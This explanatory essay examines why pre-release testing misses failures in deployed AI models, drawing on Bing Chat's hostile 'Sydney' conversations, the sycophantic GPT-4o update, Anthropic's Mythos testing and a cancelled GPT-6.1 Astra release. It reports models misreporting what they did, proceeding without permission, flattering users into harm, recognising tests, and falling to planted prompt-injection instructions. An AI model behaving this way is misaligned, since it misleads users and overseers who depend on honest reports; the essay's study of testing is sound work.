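# Why Testing Misses Failures in Released AI Models: Too Little Effort, Unmeasured Traits or the Limits of Finite Search

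## What testing before release does, and three explanations for what it misses

Pre-release testing of an AI model is everything a developer or outside tester does to find faults in the model before users get it. AI models need such testing more than most software does, because nobody writes their behaviour down line by line. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text and then adjust it by rewarding the responses they prefer. The result is a network of billions of numbers that no engineer can read like a program, so people have to try the model out to learn how it behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and they cannot yet give quantified assurances that a model will avoid a given harmful behaviour.

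Developers' tests have repeatedly missed serious faults that some models then showed in use. There are three competing explanations: developers tested too hastily and on too small a budget, the tests measured the wrong things, or no practical amount of testing could cover what millions of people will ask of a model.

### How developers check a model

Most testing before release consists of evaluations. These are fixed sets of prompts or tasks, with a scoring rule, that testers run on a model to measure one ability or trait. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, likens a benchmark (a standard evaluation for comparing models) to an exam a student takes in class. A tester might give the model five hundred questions about medicines and have a program, a person or a second model mark each reply. Because the questions stay the same, the developer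 can compare the score with the previous version's.

A benchmark score holds only for the questions in the benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of models that researchers had trained further to sound warm. The warm versions were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists three general weaknesses of this kind of testing. First, the prompts may not cover every kind of bad behaviour. Second, testers choose the prompts with known faults in mind, so the results are a poor guide to how often a fault will occur in everyday use. Third, models can often recognise that they are taking a test.

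In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Google describes it as less structured than evaluation, with specialist teams attacking the system. Attackers can adapt to the model's responses, so they find worst cases that no fixed list of tests contains. A successful attack proves that a fault exists, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. Failing to find a fault is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a different attacker might have succeeded.

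Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows how much test results depend on the attacker. A system card is the document in which a developer publishes its test results. The security company Gray Swan built a program that plants malicious instructions in material the model reads while coding. With 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the program succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan also trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, which succeeded 56.87% of the time on the same scenarios. Anthropic treats the stronger attacker as a stress test, well beyond what it expects in the real world, and all of that attacker's successes came on requests that Anthropic's safeguards had passed to an older model. Even so, the sixfold difference came from the attacker, and a developer who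 had run only the first program could not have known about it.

A third kind of check is informal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), experienced staff spend a good deal of time talking with each new model before launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks". (Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them.) They can notice an odd tone that nobody thought to score, but managers can easily overrule their impressions when all the scores look good.

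Near the end of testing, the developer runs an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. This is the first test of the model on its use distribution, which is the mix of requests and situations that people bring to it and how often each occurs. But ratings measure what users like, so a reply that pleases a user gets a thumbs-up even if it harms them.

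In a staged release, the developer gives the model first to a few monitored users and widens access only if no serious fault appears. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out such a plan for GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, under which a small group of testers would get access before other defenders. This lets a developer observe the model on real tasks while few people can be harmed. However, the first users are seldom typical, so a trial with security testers will not show how the model treats a lonely teenager.

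*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs no live users. It takes recent conversations that people had with an older model, removes the older model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. The test prompts therefore match the variety of recent use but don't go beyond it.

A large launch combines most of these. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions offline tests, internal and external attacks, reruns of attacks that had worked on earlier models, and a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts to look for misbehaviour, and its experts reviewed hundreds by hand. Although this is a lot of work for a laboratory, it is very little compared with the traffic of a popular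 chatbot.

### Finding a fault and acting on it

A missed failure is a fault that appeared in use and that testing either did not find or found without stopping the release. In the second case, the developer releases the model despite a sign of trouble, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that some expert testers felt was slightly off. More searching might find the faults that testers miss, but preventing releases like this one requires a different rule about what can halt a launch.

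OpenAI's handling of deception shows how such a rule can change. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had used its deception evaluations more to track progress than to block launches, and promised to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch from then on. In September 2026, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had and had not done, and at asking permission before continuing with tasks. OpenAI confirmed that its own testing had found the shortfall, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

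A list of missed failures never includes cancelled releases, so it can help explain why testing fails but cannot show how often it does.

### Three claims about what would have happened otherwise

Each explanation comes down to a claim about what a different course of action would have achieved.

According to the effort explanation, the developer had the right tests and would have caught the fault in time if it had run them for longer or on more cases, or had acted on the results. Competition makes this plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company risks losing market share to less cautious rivals if it delays a model for more testing.

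According to the measurement explanation, testing missed the failure because no test measured the trait that caused it. Another year of the same tests would still have missed it, but a test for that trait would have caught it. This explanation applies only if someone could have named the trait before release. Engineers can write a test for any failure after it happens, so without this condition every missed failure would count as a failure of measurement.

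According to the limits explanation, no search the developer could feasibly have run would have found the fault. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives the general reasons. Users change their behaviour in response to a system, new and unintended uses emerge after release, and the data a system receives change over time. Testers can catch certain classes of failure beforehand but cannot fully anticipate the rest. Some of the failures they miss are tail failures, which occur in so few conversations that a test sample will probably not contain one.

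### Four questions to ask of a case

Nobody can rerun a launch to see which explanation is true, but the answers to four questions about the record can make each one more or less likely. The table shows which answers would favour each explanation.

| Question | Favours effort | Favours measurement | Favours limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a warning before release? | Yes: a bad score, a tester's note, a test cut short | None from the evaluations, perhaps some unease among hands-on testers | No |
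| Had the trait already been named? | Yes, and a test for it existed | Yes, but no release test covered it | No, or only in terms too vague to test |
| How common was the fault in ordinary use, judged by how soon users found it? | Fairly common: days or weeks | Common: often days | Rare, or confined to odd circumstances: often months |
| What did it take to catch the fault afterwards? | More runs of the old tests, or a second look at their results | A new test, often a small one | A huge search, or knowledge of the exact circumstances |

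Suppose a company releases a cooking assistant that sometimes puts nuts back into a recipe after the user has mentioned a nut allergy. In one version, the company misses the problem because it puts too little effort into testing. It has a test of 2,000 allergy conversations but runs only 50 of them in the rush before launch. The assistant fails one, and a manager puts that down to chance. Complaints arrive within two weeks, and when the company runs the other 1,950 conversations, it finds about forty more failures.

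Suppose instead that the company's tests cover flavour, cooking times and food poisoning. Its written rules require the assistant to respect allergies, but no test checks whether it still does so ten messages later. Users complain on the second day. An engineer writes thirty test conversations in an afternoon, and the assistant suggests nuts again in six of them. Here the better explanation is that the company failed to measure the trait, because its own rules already named it and the missing test was quick to write.

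In a third version, the company has the allergy test, runs all of it and sees no failures. The model includes nuts only when a user switches language halfway through and then pastes in a very long recipe. The first complaint comes after five months, and even with that complaint to work from, the engineers need three weeks to reproduce the fault. This version favours the limits of finite search as the explanation.

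Real records are messier, and each question can mislead. Warnings look clearer in hindsight, and testers raise many worries that come to nothing, so one correct warning means more if the same people did not write fifty others. How quickly a fault is discovered depends on the number of users as well as on the fault. If a service handles five million conversations a day, a fault that affects one in a million will occur about five times on the first day. The share of conversations affected is the relevant figure, but outsiders rarely have it. The fourth question is the easiest to misuse, because people find a fault quickly when they know what they are looking for. If a test written after the failure finds the fault with little effort, that supports the measurement explanation only if somebody had reason to write the test beforehand.

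### When more than one explanation holds

A single failure can have several causes. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour round of testing before the company began using the model widely in-house as an agent, a model that takes actions with tools, such as running code. A team ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use.

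Anthropic later gave reasons that fall under all three headings. One was effort, since the short window had pushed testers towards the most blatant failures. Another was closer to a gap in measurement. The company's automated auditor had trouble simulating very long tasks, so the tests did too little to probe the behaviour that worried the company most. The other two reasons concern the limits of finite search. Many of the worst behaviours were rare, and finding them would have taken a large number of transcripts. The company had also kept the test group small for safety, and a small group could not supply the variety of settings that the model met later. More time would have eased the first problem, but it would not have removed the last one, because every extra tester would have added risk.

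The limits explanation also has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, complete testing is logically impossible. A finite list of tests cannot contain every possible conversation, and nobody can test a situation that does not exist yet, such as a model using a tool that another company will release next year. In the weak form, the search is possible but too expensive. Williams and colleagues expect their replay method to approach full coverage as the data grow without limit. If so, finding ordinary rare faults depends on how much a developer spends. But they add that a model's new abilities may bring risks that old conversations would not reveal, and more replay would not find those.

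The weak form of the limits explanation depends on what testing costs, which changes over time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that realistic evaluations are often slow and costly, especially when they need many qualified participants or a great deal of computing. OpenAI argues that replay lets testers increase coverage by using more computing power instead of more staff time. A fault that was out of reach one year may therefore be affordable to find the next. What is affordable also depends on who is paying. If a month's delay and ten times the computing would have exposed a fault, a critic can attribute the miss to too little effort while the developer attributes it to the limits of search, even if they agree on every fact. Anyone who uses the weak form should therefore say roughly how large a search would have been enough.

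## The case that testing was too rushed or too small

People who blame missed failures on too little effort usually point first to competition. In WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that a company that tries to anticipate every type of interaction may take so long that competitors undercut it, and that where to draw the line is "very unclear". In the AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, Sarah Myers West, managing director of a policy research group, called the competition a "race to the bottom" and worried that products appear before anyone fully understands how they behave.

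Rushed testing can miss failures because staff run fewer tests or read the results less carefully. Outsiders, who might have tried something the staff never thought of, may get the model for only a few days or not at all. A tester who does notice something odd may have to persuade managers who have already picked a launch date. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in early 2024, told the New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, that he had not signed up for an attitude of "Let's put things out into the world and see what happens".

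### The launch of Bing Chat

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI did not release publicly until March. Microsoft had code-named an earlier version "Sydney", and the new chatbot still called itself that in some conversations.

Microsoft had done a lot of testing. According to the company's *The new Bing* (2023), the work began in late summer 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI staff attacked the model, with no safeguards in place, to see what harmful responses they could get. Experts from several fields then ran many rounds of attacks on the chatbot, while other testers used it without hostile intent and looked for shortcomings. Microsoft also partly automated its estimates of how often harm occurred. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, a program played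 the user, and GPT-4 marked the transcripts using guidelines adapted from those of expert linguists.

Hanna Wallach, who led the research on harmful content for the launch, described one of these templates in a Microsoft Research podcast. In it, a user asks how to convince a sister that dating a certain kind of person is sinful. Testers could change the details to check for prejudice about ethnicity or sexuality. Such templates test what a chatbot will write about groups of people, but the trouble after the launch was mostly about how the chatbot treated its users.

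Bing's chatbot repeatedly insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, a reporter for the Associated Press, and then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Nine days after the launch, Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that the chatbot had declared its love for him and insisted that he did not love his wife. When he changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, it listed sensible things to consider and then returned to the subject of love.

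Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, published after the first week, reported that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into responses outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suspected that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It thought most users would never see the problem, because it took a lot of prompting. The post also reported that 71% of ratings on the AI-powered answers were a thumbs-up.

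Microsoft then capped conversations, at first to five turns per session and fifty per day, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. In CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had not launched the chatbot too soon. He said it had gone wrong after two hours of a kind of conversation "that we did not anticipate", and that engineers had fixed the problem in 24 hours.

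### The warnings before the launch

Some users had encountered a similar chatbot before the launch. On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks earlier, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, it replied that nobody would listen and added the words in Mollman's title. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those reporters received in February.

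Microsoft seems to have given this little attention. According to Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, the customer service representative who answered the forum post did not understand it and asked whether it concerned Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of web services, tweeted after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his staff seemed to have missed some complaints. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023), however, reports that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive responses. If Bloomberg is right, somebody at Microsoft knew of the fault before the launch. Microsoft itself said only that insights from the earlier trials had informed the new product.

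How much Microsoft should have learned from the complaint depends on which model Gupta was using. Microsoft said in 2023 that the Indian trials used "earlier models". But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed a 2022 trial in India had used GPT-4. He had also heard that Microsoft ran the trial without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. By his account, the board then learned of the trial through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

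A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, and said that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the 2023 launch. Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises a New Yorker investigation. This does not establish whether Gupta's chatbot ran on GPT-4 or an older model.

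The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft directly. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* says the warning was against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training. According to HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn’t ready*, the Journal's sources attributed part of the hurry to Microsoft executives' misgivings about the timing of ChatGPT's launch the previous autumn. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied in general terms in an interview with Wired, saying that his company had put a lot of work into a "safety harness" but knew that it "couldn't do all the alignment in the lab".

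### How well the explanation fits Bing

Microsoft had warnings before the release, although none was a test result. Gupta's complaint was one forum thread from trials that covered several markets and lasted more than a year, and any large company receives many complaints that turn out not to matter. OpenAI reportedly advised training the model further, which is not the same as predicting that it would insult people. But Gupta's thread quoted the faulty replies almost word for word. Finding such faults is a main reason for holding a trial, and much of the effort is wasted if nobody reads the complaints.

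Microsoft also knew the general danger, because in 2016 it had withdrawn Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day of release after users drew racist and sexist messages out of it. Yet during development the company had not tried hours-long conversations with Bing about personal matters, according to an NPR interview, carried by LAist, with Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president responsible for search. Mehdi said that Microsoft "didn't quite predict" such use. His answer supports the measurement explanation as much as the effort one, since more rounds of the existing tests might never have included a long, intimate chat.

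Users found the fault within about a week, which suggests that it was fairly common. Mehdi disagreed, telling NPR that the bad cases were "literally a handful" out of a million previews. But his figure is a share of all previews, and the fault could well have been rare across all chats and still easy to find in long ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that one chat in 200 runs past fifteen questions, and that one in twenty of those turns hostile. Then only one chat in 4,000 turns hostile overall, and a tester who samples 1,000 ordinary chats has a 78% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A tester who deliberately holds forty long chats has an 87% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

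Roose didn't need special equipment to catch the problem either, only an evening of typing. A paid tester could also chat for two hours, which weakens the claim that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made to Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Even if Scott was right about labs, Microsoft had already run trials outside one, and a user had reported the problem.

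The limits explanation therefore fits the Bing case poorly. The effort explanation fits the neglected complaint and OpenAI's reported warning, but it fits less well with the months of testing, which was not a short period by industry standards then or since.

### Shorter test periods

Two later newspaper investigations concern how much time testers had. In 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that testers squeezed the evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply a recently adopted protocol for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example by teaching someone to build a biological weapon. "We basically failed at the process," one of three anonymous sources said.

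OpenAI partly conceded the point. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed" and this was "not the best way to do it". To prepare for the rush, the team had done practice runs in the weeks before, arranged for human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and agreed with company leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" and promised more time in future.

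A year later, the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk further. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI now gave safety evaluators days to test its most powerful models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless". Storyboard18's *OpenAI scales back AI safety testing* reports that the Financial Times had eight sources and that OpenAI was about to release its o3 model. OpenAI responded that it still prioritized safety, using automated tools and testing nearly final versions of its models.

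That answer has some merit. If a program can do in an afternoon what took a team of contractors a month in 2022, the fall from six months to one week overstates the fall in testing. But automation mainly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. It helps less when a person needs several days with a new model to notice what is odd about it. A very short testing period also leaves little time to act on the results. OpenAI warned the advisers who were to review the GPT-4o results that they would have limited time to analyse them.

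### Outside testers in 2026

Testers from outside the company are also short of time, and they have limited access to the model. In July 2026, several told reporters for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some testers now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. They said they often share one connection to the model with other testers, and that a cap on requests stops them from running large evaluations in the time they have.

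Money also limits testing, because telling better models apart takes harder tests, which use more computing power and cost more to build. Chris Canal, who runs the model-evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which the model must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

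Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, attributes these problems to evaluators' dependence on companies for access. Companies grant it voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who asks for three more weeks, or publishes an embarrassing result, may not be given access to the next model.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving the UK AI Security Institute access to it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute tests advanced models for the British government, and no developer had previously kept a major model from it before launch. Comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic gave no public reason. In April, the institute had tested an early version of Mythos, which became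 the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The consequences for safety are hard to judge. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, so any fault would reach fewer people than in an open launch, and American testers may have run similar checks. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic, and its spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that the institute continued to work with the company and had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. One refusal does not amount to a policy, but it confirms Chan's point that access depends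 on the developer's goodwill, even when the tester is a government.

### From short testing to a missed fault

None of these reports establishes that a lack of time caused a particular failure. A short test period means that testers could have missed a fault, but showing that they did requires identifying the fault and arguing that more time would have exposed it. The Washington Post's article on GPT-4o identifies no such fault, and the employees it describes expected the model to pass. GPT-4o did become notorious later, after an update in April 2025 made it flatter its users. But the rushed week in 2024 was for tests of catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, and another month of those tests would not have revealed the flattery. Better evidence of haste in that case is that, before releasing the update, OpenAI overruled expert testers who felt something was off.

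The sources also have their own points of view. People who talk to reporters about a rushed launch are often those who lost the argument inside the company, while its spokespeople have a strong incentive to call the testing sufficient. Reporters, too, are more likely to investigate a rushed launch than an unhurried one. Newspaper reports on a few launches at one company can't establish whether shorter testing misses more faults. A fair comparison would cover many releases, some tested for longer than others, and count the faults users later found in each, adjusting for how many users each model had.

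Testimony from the people who ran a test carries more weight, if they can say what the hurry made them skip. Anthropic, for example, admitted that a 24-hour window had pushed its testers towards the most blatant failures. A fault that outsiders found quickly and by ordinary means is stronger evidence still, because it shows what a modest extra search would have found. Bing Chat meets this standard, and the Grok chatbot of July 2025 appears to as well, since its users noticed its antisemitic posts almost at once. But speed alone proves little when a chatbot has many users. How much any one finder had to do matters more, and Roose held only a single long conversation with Bing Chat.

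### The remedy, and launches that fail after long testing

If too little effort is the problem, governments could require more. They could set a minimum test period, guarantee outside testers access to models, and give somebody other than the product team the power to delay a launch. In her interview with CBS, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an institute for ethical AI, compared AI with medicine, where a company must show that it has run clinical trials and knows the side effects before it can sell a drug. In response to the Mythos 5.1 episode, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Even Smith, while defending the Bing launch, said he would probably support a regulator for AI like the one for American aviation.

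Some of these measures would have helped more than others with Bing. Outside testers with a few weeks and no script might well have had the conversation that Microsoft's staff did not. The power to delay a launch is harder to assess because it already existed on paper. Microsoft said in 2023 that it and OpenAI had set up a joint process in 2021 to review advanced models before their first release. If Kokotajlo's account is right, the board heard about the strange behaviour and let the launch go ahead. The power to delay only helps if board members are willing to use it when a product is due.

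Some evaluators think that testing a model just before release comes too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, accepts that testing before release is probably necessary but argues that it is not enough. A developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public does, and thieves may steal it. A longer test just before launch cannot prevent harm that has already happened. METR recommends testing earlier, at the latest before staff use a model widely, along with monitoring inside the company and more openness about test results.

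Microsoft's executives raised a different objection, that products also fail after long testing. Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible AI engineering, said in CTech's *Bird’s eye view* that her team had spent a long time preparing Bing Chat, but that it "was not fully tested until it reached the users". This may be true, but it does not justify the size of the preview, which Mehdi put at a million users within weeks, spread over more than 169 countries. If only real users could reveal the fault, a few thousand would probably have been enough, provided somebody read what they wrote.

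The history of GPT-4, the model inside Bing Chat, supports the objection better than the executives' remarks do. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months, and critics of the company's later haste cite this as the standard it no longer meets. Those six months did not prevent Sydney, because the two companies were testing for other dangers. A legal minimum of six months would have made no difference unless someone had also thought to test how the chatbot behaved towards a user late in a long conversation.

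## The case that nobody measured the trait that failed

People who favour the measurement explanation think testing usually fails as it did with Bing Chat, because nobody tests for the trait that goes wrong. An evaluation gives results only for the trait it scores, so running it for longer makes those results more precise but provides no information about other traits.

Suppose a developer asks a model 500 medical questions and it gets 10% of them wrong. The margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. Asking 5,000 questions would shrink it to about 0.8 points and give the developer a very good estimate of how often the model gets medical facts wrong, but it wouldn't show whether the model will congratulate a patient who has decided to stop taking her medicine.

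A fault sometimes shows up in a test meant for something else. A model that agrees with everyone will lose marks on a medical test if some of the questions include a patient's mistaken guess. But developers can't rely on this, because when researchers trained models to sound warm, the models' errors barely showed up on benchmarks.

### When a score rewards the fault

User approval can be worse than no test at all, because it can rise as the model gets worse. Developers want to know whether a model helps people, but that is hard to measure, so they use ratings as a proxy. Ratings usually match helpfulness, because people dislike wrong or useless answers, but they can mislead when a user would rather hear something untrue. Someone who asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant may give a thumbs-down to a careful list of risks and a thumbs-up to "Go for it!" The second reply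 would score higher in an A/B test, and a larger test would only make the developer more confident that it was better. If the developer also trains the model on the ratings, the model will give more replies of that kind.

Some evidence suggests that people reward flattery. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Mikhail Parakhin, the former Bing executive, as saying that people are "ridiculously sensitive" to others' honest opinions and take them as insults. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment in which participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and more trustworthy. These answers also left them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict.

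Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in data that developers use for training. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the better reply in each pair, and had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model that uses these differences to estimate the probability that people will prefer one reply to the other. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful replies.

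More recent work suggests that the effect is weak on average but depends heavily on who does the rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human ratings, including the Anthropic one. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare models) and only 1.5 in Community Alignment (a dataset from five countries). Much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right. But when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

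Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, because its voters are real users judging replies to their own prompts. According to Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. So the weak averages do not show that training on users' ratings is safe.

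Replacing users with an automated judge may not solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on the verdicts of an AI judge whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

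### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, when 500 million people used the chatbot each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had already updated the model several times to improve its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers tried many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

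The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, more recent data and memory, which is what ChatGPT stores about a user from earlier conversations. One change added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes responses and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. OpenAI already combined several other signals into these scores, such as whether a response is correct, safe and in line with the company's rules.

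Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal takes one point off a flattering reply, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. With any one of the changes, a flattering reply still loses 0.6 points overall, so testing that change alone would reveal no problem. With all three, the reply gains 0.2 points overall, so training will produce more flattery.

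The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's usual evaluations, including those of its behaviour, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered deliberate misuse, so they were poorly suited to finding harm that the model might do by being too obliging. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process.

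The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, despite good results from its evaluations and an A/B test. It released the update, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

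The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the new model's replies. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that the model praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. It told a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI said the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

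By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The original system prompt may have worsened the sycophancy. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted both the original prompt and its replacement. The original included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", and the replacement told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, said publicly that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

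Goldman came across the fault without looking for it. When she asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline, it called her material "absolutely pivotal" and praised her "great instincts". If ordinary requests for feedback produced replies like this, a tester could probably have found the fault by giving a few dozen drafts to the old and new models and comparing the replies.

### Whether the missing test was a lack of effort

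Researchers already knew about sycophancy by April 2025. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported an experiment in which nearly all the models rejected false statements almost every time when users gave no opinion. But if a user said they agreed with a statement, the models tended to abandon their correct answer and agree too.

Sharma and colleagues had tested five assistants that same year, including GPT-4. In one test, they asked a factual question and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One early Claude model wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, they asked for comments on an argument, poem or piece of mathematics, sometimes adding a remark such as "I really like the argument". The assistants praised the text more when the user said they liked it. The researchers published their test questions and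 code.

OpenAI had also written a rule against sycophancy into its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a new version in February, ten weeks before the update, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* drew attention to its passage on excessive agreement. The version in force when the update launched, dated 11 April (OpenAI, 2025), had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It told the assistant to act as a sounding board "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". In one of its examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and the bad reply praises the poem without mentioning the syllables. An engineer could have turned that example into a test case in a few minutes.

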